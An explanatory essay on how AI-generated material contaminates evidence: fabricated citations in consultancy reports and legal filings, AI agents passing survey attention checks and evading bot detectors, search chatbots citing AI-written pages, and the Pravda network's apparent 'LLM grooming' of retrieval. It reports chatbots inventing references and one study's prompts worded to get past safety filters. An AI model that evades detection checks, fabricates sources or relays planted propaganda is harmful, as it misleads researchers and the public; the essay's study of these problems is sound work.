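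Accenture said it would correct and republish the paper. It attributed the problems to human error and said it had found "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but wouldn't explain how it reached that conclusion. The dispute is hard to settle because GPTZero's definition of a hallucinated reference includes real publications with a wrong title, date or author, which are mistakes that people and ordinary citation software also make. Tech Times UK called all 31 flagged references fake in its headline, but in the article it warned readers not to describe them as studies proven not to exist.

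GPTZero infers AI use from patterns in the errors. In KPMG's case, it argues that no human would consistently paraphrase titles and mistake topics for authors. That is persuasive, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) still lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports a more direct clue in PwC's Middle East reports, where one source address ended in "chatgpt.com". ChatGPT adds a tag like that to its links, so somebody probably copied the address from a chatbot's answer, but this doesn't prove that the chatbot wrote the report. GPTZero has uncovered most of the consultancy cases and sells software for finding bad references, so its counts warrant caution where nobody else has verified them.

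Courts provide the largest public tally, because opposing lawyers look up the cases in each other's filings and judges put the results on record. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, mentions sanctions in over 2,000 court cases. Such totals include only the fakes that somebody caught, so they grow with the amount of checking as well as with the number of fakes. Lawyers sometimes repeat the mistake after being caught. In June 2026 Techdirt reported that lawyers for an American campaign group had cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

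Some tallies of AI failures also include cases in which nobody showed that AI was involved. Newsroom America describes a database that lists a court case in which the lawyer had expressly denied using AI for the passage in question, and the court had not established that AI was responsible. An invented reference is worthless as evidence whoever made it up, but anyone who uses these lists to estimate how much damage AI has done should remove such cases.

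### Phantoms that other people cite

An invented reference does more harm when somebody else repeats it. The clearest documented example is a report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes by EY Canada, part of another of the four largest accounting firms. The report attributed a statistic to a McKinsey study that did not exist. According to Information Age, GPTZero traced the reference to an obscure financial technology blog from six months earlier, and EY's list of sources repeated it word for word. An earlier instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that newspapers then used EY's report. EY removed the report from its website after the investigation, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*, but that doesn't correct the articles that had already used it.

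An analyst who found the statistic in a newspaper that credited EY and McKinsey would see three respectable sources, though all of them relied on the same blog post. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls these repeated errors "secondary hallucinations". In The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*, he warns that both people and AI systems reuse consultancies' reports because the firms are so credible.

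Zhao and colleagues found signs of the same problem in research. In all four collections, a growing share of references match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar, which creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' bibliographies. The increase has been steep since 2024. An author who searches for such a title to check that it exists will find an entry, much as Wikipedia's editors could find a published source for a claim that had started on Wikipedia.

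Some of these repeats may not be copies. When three or more of Naser's models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining 4.4 per cent are probably real works that his databases lacked, but others may be phantoms that several models invented independently. Two papers with the same phantom may therefore have each got it from a chatbot. Direct evidence of copying, like the matching entries in the blog and EY's report, is still scarce.

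## AI answers in surveys and opinion polls

Forecasters rely on polls when there are no records, such as when estimating how people will vote or whether they plan to spend less next year. Election forecasts often start from an average of many polls, so a bad poll can affect a forecast even if the forecaster never reads it. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated most of its data. The firm described this as an experiment to show the industry's "vulnerabilities", according to *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026). By then the *New York Times* and other publishers of polling averages had picked up its numbers. In *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers*, Innovating for the Public Good (2026) found the fake pollster in AI platforms' answers about 15 of the 63 midterm races it was monitoring.

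Wedgewood mostly invented its results, so it didn't need AI respondents. AI can also contaminate genuine surveys by answering them, and how easily depends on how the pollster finds respondents. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in survey, and respondents usually receive a small payment. For a probability-based panel, the pollster picks people at random, for example from a list of all home addresses. Academics often use opt-in sites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people take part in studies for money.

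### Three ways for AI to answer a survey

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases that are often conflated in the debate. In the first, a person uses AI to help with some answers, typically the written ones. In the second, a person gives an AI agent a survey link and the agent completes the survey. In the third, AI agents operate undetected as members of a survey panel. They hold accounts, receive invitations and complete one survey after another with no human involvement.

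An answer that a respondent has tidied up with a chatbot may still express that person's opinion, but an answer produced by an AI agent does not represent any respondent's view. Agents enrolled as panel members would be the most serious problem for pollsters because one operator could run many of them. They are also much harder to set up, since each needs a credible account history and must pass the panel company's device and identity checks.

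Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that AI can also affect results indirectly, because people who suspect that the other player in an online experiment is a machine may cooperate or trust less, even if no machine is present.

### How few answers it takes

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested an AI agent on 20 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents and simple bots. The agent took each check 300 times and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent.

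He then calculated, without adding agents to any of the polls, how many biased responses would have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Adding between 10 and 52 responses would have flipped the predicted winner, and adding 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

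The numbers are small because the leads were small. Suppose that 720 of 1,500 respondents back candidate A, 705 back candidate B and 75 are undecided. A leads by 48 to 47 per cent. Fifteen extra answers for B make it 720 each. In general,

answers needed to erase a lead = lead × sample size = 0.01 × 1,500 = 15

and one more puts B ahead. If the fake respondents take the places of genuine ones instead of adding to them, the number is still about 15, because the people they displace would have split almost evenly.

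A one-point lead was weak evidence to begin with, however, because the margin of error on the gap between two candidates in a poll this size is about 5 points. If sampling error were the only problem, the poll would imply roughly a 65 per cent chance that A is really ahead. The fifteen fake answers reduce that to 50 per cent. About 95 fake answers would give B a 5-point lead, which a forecaster would have more reason to believe.

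### Weighting and poll averages

Pollsters give extra weight to respondents from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. This weighting relies on what respondents say about who they are, so it can't remove a false answer from a respondent with a plausible profile. When Westwood told his AI agent to favour one party, its choice of candidate changed almost completely but the party affiliation it reported stayed about the same, so weighting by party would not have helped.

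Weighting can even increase the error that fake respondents cause. If ten of them claim to belong to a group whose answers are weighted by 1.5, they count as fifteen people. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that people who fake their answers for money disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers want more respondents from those groups and claiming to belong to them qualifies people for more surveys.

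Averaging polls protects against an attack on one poll, but not on several. If ten polls of 1,500 people each show A ahead by one point, fifteen fake answers in one of them move the average by only 0.1 points. But when Westwood simulated an attack on five polls out of ten, fewer than 30 biased answers in each were enough to turn a narrow lead in the average into a statistical tie. For a one-point lead, that is again about 1 per cent of all the answers in the ten polls.

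A wrong average also distorts the forecast more than a single wrong poll does. Counting only sampling error, ten clean polls with a one-point lead would imply about a 90 per cent chance that A is ahead, compared with 65 per cent for one poll. Erasing the lead lowers either estimate to 50 per cent. Averaging shrinks random errors but leaves a shared bias as large as before. Sensible forecasters allow for shared polling errors and would start below 90 per cent, but they would still be overconfident if they made no allowance for an attack.

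### How many agents are in the panels

Westwood showed what an agent could do but did not measure how common agents are in surveys. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and his colleagues tried to count them in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions from 10 platforms. Their tests flagged 11 to 16 per cent of responses on MTurk as coming from agents, and at most 1 per cent everywhere else.

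Even the flagged responses probably didn't come from modern AI. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of the scripted bots that have been a problem in online surveys for decades. The chatbots that the team ran through the survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers were several times larger than any effect of agents or AI assistance.

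Prolific has a financial interest in these results. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company funded the study and built the main detection tool. Two of the authors work there and a third used to advise it. The study also concluded that panels that recruit their own members, as Prolific does, give better data than marketplaces that resell other companies' respondents. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that nobody can verify the claims because Prolific hasn't given outside researchers access to its detection tool.

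In Prolific's own test, the checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Missed AI responses are a bigger concern than false alarms, since the checker flagged so few responses on most platforms. The 125 AI surveys came from only five systems, four well-known chatbots and Prolific's own agent, so the test provides little evidence of how well the checker detects agents that others have designed to evade it. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, and researchers who skip that filter may get worse data.

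Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide a check from university researchers. They tried 12 tests for AI on 211 people who took the survey in person and on a range of agents. Some tests were useless because too many humans failed them. The researchers kept the five that caught many agents and few humans, then used them on seven platforms:

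| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

These rates are well above Gordon's 1 per cent, but not everybody who failed was an agent. People at home can look up answers or paste in text from a chatbot, which was harder to do in front of a research assistant. Prolific's 6.0 per cent is only 12 people, and the difference from the in-person group could be due to chance. The results for Qualtrics and Clickworker are harder to reconcile with a rate of 1 per cent, unless most of those who failed were humans getting help. MTurk had by far the worst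 results in both studies, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Suspect responses changed at least one result. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This question was unusually likely to show an effect, since people who use AI on surveys presumably have fewer objections to it.

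Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that many better agents escaped detection. Six agents built by outside experts who hadn't seen the tests all failed. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That would deter anyone trying to profit, but not someone who wants to move a poll, because fifteen completed surveys would cost less than $100. The operator would still need fifteen accounts and would have to get them all into the same poll.

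### Closed code on both sides

In February 2026 the journal that had published Westwood's paper carried a letter, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026). Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied that contamination was already "real and substantial". Their evidence, according to Zhang and colleagues, was an audit of one platform for unusual typing speeds and pasted text.

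Rothschild and colleagues wrote a rebuttal, which the journal rejected in May. They argue that Westwood and Frederick measured people getting help from AI, an old problem with known remedies, and gave no sign of having tried those remedies before reporting a rate. Westwood's own paper showed that an agent can complete a survey, but not that agents can remain members of a survey panel. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his agent's code and that the later audit did not include its questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. Gordon co-wrote the rebuttal, and David Rothschild, a researcher at Microsoft, formerly advised Prolific.

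The rebuttal's definitions are an improvement. Its complaint about secrecy is weaker, because the same objection applies to Prolific's checker. Both sides have some excuse for secrecy. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents need information about the tests to beat them, so publishing a full detector or a successful agent helps cheats.

To show that panels are in danger, Westwood's side would need agents that can enrol, maintain an identity under the company's scrutiny, and complete enough surveys to change a result without visible anomalies. Prolific's side would need to let outsiders test its checker with agents they designed themselves and count its false alarms. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' defences against determined opponents.

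Such a test can be run without anyone publishing code. Slides by DeLuca (2026) describe a planned contest in which competing detectors would classify 500 real people and 500 runs of each attacker's agent as human or bot. Judges at MIT would hold the answer key, and wrongly flagging humans would count against a detector as much as missing bots.

### People who paste in an answer

The evidence is better for the first case, in which people get help from AI, though the rates vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. They looked for respondents who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, and also asked whether people had used AI. These checks identified 8 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 84 per cent on MTurk as using AI. Each group had about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents only four,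 but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance.

Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34 per cent of Prolific users said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions, though this may reflect occasional use more than behaviour in any one survey. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something. That is an upper limit on AI use, because people also copy text to look up a word or translate it. In the main study, after the researchers had blocked pasting and added other checks, 4.7 per cent tried to copy or paste.

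Asking people not to use AI may be enough on some platforms. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific users not to use it, and none appeared to. But Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 24 per cent of crowd workers used AI despite being asked not to. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected AI use, though it stayed above 27 per cent, and 29 per cent of the responses were then useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

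Suspected AI answers in the drone survey were longer than the others (a median of 31 words against 12) and more alike. They mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one in human answers. Humans were nearly three times as likely to want their data deleted. When asked whom they would invite to dinner, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, compared with only one of the other respondents. Earlier research that Xu and Malkin review also found that AI answers were more positive, and Zulkey (2024) calls them "suspiciously nice". As with AI-written web pages, an analyst could mistake this positive tone for a more contented public.

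Suspected AI users' multiple-choice answers also differed from other respondents' on six of nine opinion questions, though chatbots may not have caused the difference. Only 67 per cent of suspected users passed a simple comprehension question that current chatbots answer correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others. Many suspected users were probably pasting in chatbot text for the written answers and clicking through the rest without reading.

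### Bogus respondents without AI

Careless and dishonest humans can distort a poll by more than the agents in Westwood's calculations. Mercer surveyed 11,114 American adults for Pew Research Center just after the 2024 election, through an opt-in marketplace. Eighteen per cent fell for at least one of his four trap questions, and 10 per cent claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Only about 1 per cent of the written answers were probably AI-generated, although he warns that subtler ones may have escaped notice.

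The weighted poll had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied, close to the actual result, which Trump won by about 2 points. Removing everyone who fell for a trap put Harris ahead by 3. An automated screening service put her ahead by 6. The cleaner samples gave worse results because genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and bogus respondents, who tended to name the winner, had offset this. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, bogus respondents favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. A forecaster therefore can't assume that bogus respondents always favour the same party, or judge a screening method by whether it brings one poll closer to the result.

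Bogus respondents especially distort estimates of rare behaviour, because they often say yes to everything. In 2025 the Bible Society published a YouGov poll in which 12 per cent of people in England and Wales said they attended church at least monthly, up from 8 per cent in 2018. If the true figure had stayed at 8 per cent, bogus respondents who always claimed to attend could have produced that increase by making up only about 4.3 per cent of the sample. The society withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent responses (Research Live, *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*). Nobody has shown that AI was involved. NatCen's *No revival in sight* puts attendance below its pre-pandemic level.

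### What random selection and identity checks prevent

Random selection removes most of the opportunity for large-scale fraud. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of methods, compares what a cheat could earn from opt-in and randomly selected panels. Someone with five bots that each took 200 one-dollar surveys a day could make $30,000 a month from opt-in panels. People can't volunteer for Pew's own panel or open a second account. Its members take fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 each, so a cheat would make about $22 a month.

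Random selection also protects against political manipulation, since an operator can't choose to be among the few people who receive a letter. Westwood agrees that polls based on random telephone numbers or addresses are probably immune to his attack. A panel member could still ask a chatbot for an answer, but that would affect only that person's responses. Kennedy notes, however, that some probability-based polls in recent elections were far off because of poor weighting.

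Opt-in companies rely on identity checks instead. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists what an AI agent would need to join the company's panel, including a phone number from a major American carrier, details that match public records and a consistent location. These requirements make each fake account expensive, which matters if an operator needs fifteen. They can't stop a verified member from using AI to answer, and 8.6 per cent of Verasight's respondents failed at least one of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

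Some identity checks make a survey sample less reliable. Mercer also tried keeping only respondents whose names and addresses matched a commercial list of voters. About half the sample, mostly genuine respondents, refused to give their details. Some bogus respondents matched, perhaps with somebody else's details. The share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions rose from 7 per cent in the full sample to 12 per cent among those who passed the check.

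## What AI search tools and open-source investigators pick up

Contaminated material affects a forecast only if someone finds and uses it, and AI search tools now do much of the finding. Human investigators work more slowly and check more, but many of their checks date from a time when convincing fakes were hard to make.

### How often AI search tools cite AI-written pages

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions about politics and health came from real conversations with AI search tools in spring 2025, and those about the environment from users of a climate chatbot. The tools cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them, and Pangram labelled 16 per cent of those as AI-generated.

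AI-written pages made up 27.8 per cent of the sources Copilot cited, 14.7 per cent of Gemini's, 9.4 per cent of Perplexity's and 7.3 per cent of ChatGPT's. By topic, the share was 16.3 per cent for health, 13.3 per cent for the environment and 11.1 per cent for politics. The paper's introduction ranks the environment first, which is true of the number of AI-written pages but not their share, because answers on the environment cited more pages of every kind. The topic figures and ChatGPT's figure are too low because the totals include pages whose text the researchers couldn't extract. ChatGPT's share would be about 10 per cent if text could be extracted from its sources as often as from the other tools' sources.

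The overall figure of 16 per cent is probably an underestimate. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI content farms, and it missed 31 per cent of them. If it missed the same share of AI-generated pages among those cited, and wrongly flagged almost no human-written ones, the true figure would be about 23 per cent.

Most of the AI-written pages came from sites that the tools rarely cited. The 25 most-cited sites supplied 23.8 per cent of all citations but only 2.9 per cent of the AI-written pages. The AI-written pages were mostly scattered across many sites, but factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", supplied 28 of them. Anyone who followed those links to check one AI tool's answer would have landed on the output of another. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found no disclosure of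 AI use on any of them.

The audit can't show whether the answers were wrong, because Pangram only estimates whether AI wrote a page, and nobody checked the pages' claims or whether the tools had repeated them. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined a different problem, that a cited page may not support the sentence it is attached to. The study split the tools' answers into single statements and used a language model to compare each statement with its sources. In the "deep research" modes, which browse for longer and write a full report, citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. The model's verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.62), and newer versions have since replaced the tools tested. Still, analysts need to check that a cited page supports the claim, whether or not AI wrote the page.

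### Whether search models prefer AI text

Pew found AI text on 10 per cent of crawled English pages, and on 35 per cent of those dated after ChatGPT's release. With a share of 16 per cent, the tools could be citing AI-written pages more or less often than chance would predict, depending on how many of the pages they draw on predate the release.

In 2023, Sunhao Dai and colleagues tested how search models rank human and AI text containing the same information. They had language models rewrite human passages, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Search models based on neural networks tended to rank the rewrites higher, while older methods that match keywords did not. One likely reason is that AI text is more predictable, and neural search models seem to score predictable wording as more relevant.

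It is unclear how far this applies to commercial search, which also weighs links, dates and a site's reputation. In the Bing results that He and Govindan collected, AI-dominated sites ranked about as high as other sites, which suggests that any overall advantage is small. But even a small advantage would matter when a content farm rewrites a reporter's story. If the rewrite outranks the original, the tool may cite only the rewrite, and the analyst loses the link to the reporter who established the fact.

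### Data voids and the Pravda network

A search tool is less likely to cite a false page when hundreds of accurate pages cover the same subject, but on an obscure subject the false page may be the best match available. Researchers call a query with few reliable results a data void. Forecasters often encounter data voids, because a question about a provincial election or a private company's finances may have only a handful of relevant pages in any language.

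The most-studied example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filter these sites out of its training data, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of them in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

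The Pravda network mostly republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers through sites that look independent of one another, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. A detector of AI text may therefore flag little of it, and ten Pravda sites repeating the same claim still count as one source.

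NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argued that the network's real audience was chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread. According to The Decoder, they repeated the claims in 33.5 per cent of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2 per cent and were inconclusive in the rest. The theory that somebody is deliberately feeding models false text, for training or retrieval, became known as "LLM grooming".

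In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) questioned NewsGuard's findings, saying that it hadn't published its full set of prompts, had worded some of them to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. The last criticism seems inconsistent with the breakdown above, which counts the two kinds of answer separately. The first is more serious because the choice of prompts largely determines the result.

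The researchers also ran their own test, in which they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Three questions were about broad claims that the press had already debunked, five came from NewsGuard's report, and five closely followed Pravda stories too minor for anyone to have debunked, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 per cent), but only four of these used the site to support the claim.

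Of the 34, fourteen came from NewsGuard's questions, twenty from the questions about minor stories, and none from the three broad questions. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda sites because no better source covers the subject, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

The paper has good evidence that the network didn't change what models learn in training, but weaker evidence that it wasn't deliberately trying to get search tools to cite it. If the network had changed what models learn, its claims should also have turned up in answers to broad questions, and they didn't. Three broad questions are very few, though, even when asked 96 times in all. A network that wants search tools to cite it would do best on questions that nobody else covers, and the paper concedes that somebody can create such a data void artificially. A void explains why a false page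 gets through, but somebody may still have put the page there on purpose.

Later tests have produced very different rates. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examines answers about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages. *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (InternetUA, 2026) summarises a study in which the British think tank Demos examined claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) covers subjects chosen for their data voids. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) draws on 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election, collected for a NATO research centre.

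| Test | Subject of the questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Pravda network claims | Repeated the claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda network claims, broad and narrow | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | War in Ukraine | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims by a sanctioned outlet | Supported or amplified the claim | about 17% |
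| GDI | Contested claims in known data voids | Repeated the claim | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, in Russian | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% |

The third and last rows measure how often tools cited a source, which is less serious than repeating its claims as true. Results from the tests that counted repeated claims probably vary mostly because the tests asked different questions. GDI's 70 per cent does not represent chatbots in general, but it may indicate the risk for someone whose questions fall into data voids. The Demos study also found that 31 per cent of answers used the outlet's narratives without citing it, which leaves readers with no source to check.

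The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. In Maristany de las Casas's test, 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state-attributed sources, compared with 24 per cent when the question demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. An analyst who asks a chatbot for examples that support a hypothesis therefore raises the risk of getting bad sources. Only two of the links in the test led to the Pravda network. Most of the Russian state-attributed citations came from more familiar sources such as RT, sometimes at second hand. ChatGPT, for example, cited an obscure Azerbaijani site's repost of an RT article alongside verified sources on the same subject.

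Language made an even larger difference in Latvia. The tools cited sources linked to hostile states in 9.8 per cent of English answers and 4.0 per cent of Latvian ones, far below the rate in Russian. The rate didn't rise as the election approached, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the citations mostly to how the tools retrieve pages. This is easy for an analyst to remedy, since a chatbot can translate a question into the local language before searching.

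### Forged pictures of a real attack

Human investigators face data voids too, and wars create them quickly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between Iran and the US and Israel, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had completely destroyed an American-made early-warning radar in Qatar. The *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned newspaper, relayed the announcement and posted two satellite images on X that supposedly showed the radar before and after the strike.

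*Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the images spread in several languages and got millions of views. Researchers then found the original on Google Earth, a February 2025 image of a US naval base in Bahrain. The cars in the "after" picture were in exactly the same positions as in the year-old original, so somebody had used AI to add the destruction to the old image. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) adds that some buildings had changed shape between the two pictures.

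A second fake image of the same radar needed a different method, because there was no original to find. Thompson (2026), in *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar*, compared it with the site on Google Maps. The picture showed a single octagonal antenna array, whereas the real building has three circular ones and stands among roads and other buildings. Thompson also looked for confirmation of the strike itself, but the many articles she found all repeated a single source, the Revolutionary Guards' announcement. Her verdict covered only the picture, not whether the strike happened.

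That was wise, because Iran had hit and damaged the radar. A genuine satellite image from 3 March, the day Thompson published, showed debris from the radar's north-eastern face and water left by firefighters. *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (Beaule, Charalambous and Inal, 2026) attributes this analysis to Sam Lair, a researcher at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Photographs taken on the ground appeared in April and were consistent with it, according to The Aviationist (2026). They couldn't show whether the radar still worked, and the claim that it was "completely destroyed" remained unproven.

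Exposing the forgeries should have had almost no effect on estimates of whether Iran had hit the radar, because a newspaper that wants to illustrate a victory and has no real picture will use a fake one whether or not the strike succeeded. The likelihood ratio of such a picture is close to 1, so it should never have counted as evidence. Taking the exposure as proof that the radar was intact would have been a worse mistake than ignoring the pictures.

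Fakes elsewhere in the war also showed places that had really been attacked. Authentic images showed damage at the Bahrain base in the doctored image, and Iranian missiles had hit the Qatari gas facilities that appeared in other fakes. Real pictures were scarce because satellite companies were holding them back, and DW points out that fakes took their place. Planet Labs delayed its images of the region by 14 days, and Vantor, another large provider, doesn't share images of American bases.

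Some forgers also impersonated investigators to seem credible. One account on X used the name and logo of MizarVision, a real satellite-intelligence company in Shanghai, to post a picture of burning tanks at a Qatari refinery. The smoke plumes were all at nearly the same stage, which suggested that somebody had copied and pasted them. The account was easier to expose than the picture, because it dated only from January and gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland", and because MizarVision had publicly said in February that any account using its name on X was an impostor.

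### Experts who don't exist

In the spring of 2026 a site called News-USA Today quoted five supposed experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that had never heard of any of them. EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no reply. On 9 June the site then quoted a sixth invented expert and described him as EFF's executive director.

EFF could catch the made-up experts even if nothing in the articles looked wrong, because it knows who its staff are. Most earlier cases came to light in the same way. In 2025 the technology site WinBuzzer published a quotation attributed to Corynne McSherry, who does work at EFF, with a link to an article she had never written. The same journalist reused the quotation in two later stories. When EFF complained, he replied that it "must be a case of AI slop" and said he used AI tools for research and citations.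 News-USA Today has admitted nothing, so a person, rather than an AI tool, could have made up its experts.

The people named in a false quotation are best placed to expose it, but they may never see it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a site called Sriwijaya News that credits dozens of articles a day to the television journalist Christiane Amanpour, on subjects from football to Bitcoin prices. A reader can notice something that absurd, but five plausible names spread over two months would not stand out, and an analyst could count them as five expert opinions when none was real.

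### Which checks still work

Investigators rely on several checks that depend on fabrication taking effort. They count witnesses because it used to be hard to get five people to tell the same lie. They also look at an account's history. This exposed the false MizarVision account, but a patient forger can age an account or buy an established site, as Brown Brothers Media did with newspapers. Rich visual detail used to be reassuring because it was hard to fake, but image generators now produce it with little effort.

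Geolocation, or matching a picture's buildings, terrain and shadows to a known place, catches some fakes but misses others. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, by three staff members of the human-rights group WITNESS, describes the old rule as "If you can locate it, it is more likely to be real." AI models still struggle to generate a video of a real street that holds up under close inspection. But a forger can start with genuine footage and change only the part that matters, so the landmarks still match. The *Tehran Times* image also showed a real place, but in a different country from the one claimed.

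Chatbots asked to check images and video can accept fakes, as well as false claims about when or where an image was taken. The WITNESS team gave ChatGPT an AI-generated video labelled as security footage from the Gaza border, and it suggested two crossings where the video might have been filmed. Both ChatGPT and Gemini accepted an AI-generated picture of Times Square as genuine. Gemini also accepted an October 2025 timestamp on a picture of an intact shopping centre in Iraq that had burned down that July, and mentioned the fire only when asked whether the building still looked like that. Gemini correctly located a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral, but placed it in Los Angeles when the user suggested the fires there. These few trials used models that have since been replaced, so they show a kind of failure but give little indication of how common it is now.

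The checks that worked in the cases above have something in common. Each compared the claim with a record that the forger didn't control:

- Google Earth already held the picture that somebody had altered.
- Google Maps showed what the radar looked like before the war.
- EFF knew its own staff.
- A satellite company could take a new picture of the site. When images of a burning airport terminal in Niger circulated, Vantor's own imagery helped to show that they were fake.

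A cheap model doesn't help anyone change these records. This is also why ProPublica's telephone calls settled the question of the Texas oil terminals when the company's website couldn't. The checks take time because somebody has to do them one by one, and they work best for claims about places and people that left records before the dispute began.

Watermarks and obvious errors can help identify fake images. A fake picture of burning Qatari oil fields still carried Gemini's visible watermark, and another fake, of an air strike in Iran, contained meaningless coordinates and an invisible watermark that Google adds to its AI images. But a watermark can be found only if the image was made with a tool that adds one and nobody removed it, so the absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real.

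### Mistaking real evidence for fake

Most people are poor at telling AI images from photographs. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published the results of an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements. Participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and found landscapes and city scenes especially hard. Satellite images may well be harder still. Symeon Papadopoulos, who studies media verification at the Greek research institute CERTH, told DW that most people have very little familiarity with them and would probably miss a small change.

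People who often use chatbots for writing seem to be better at recognizing AI-written text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer had people label 300 articles as human or AI-written. A majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, while people who rarely used chatbots did little better than chance. Readers like these five could help an analyst decide what to check.

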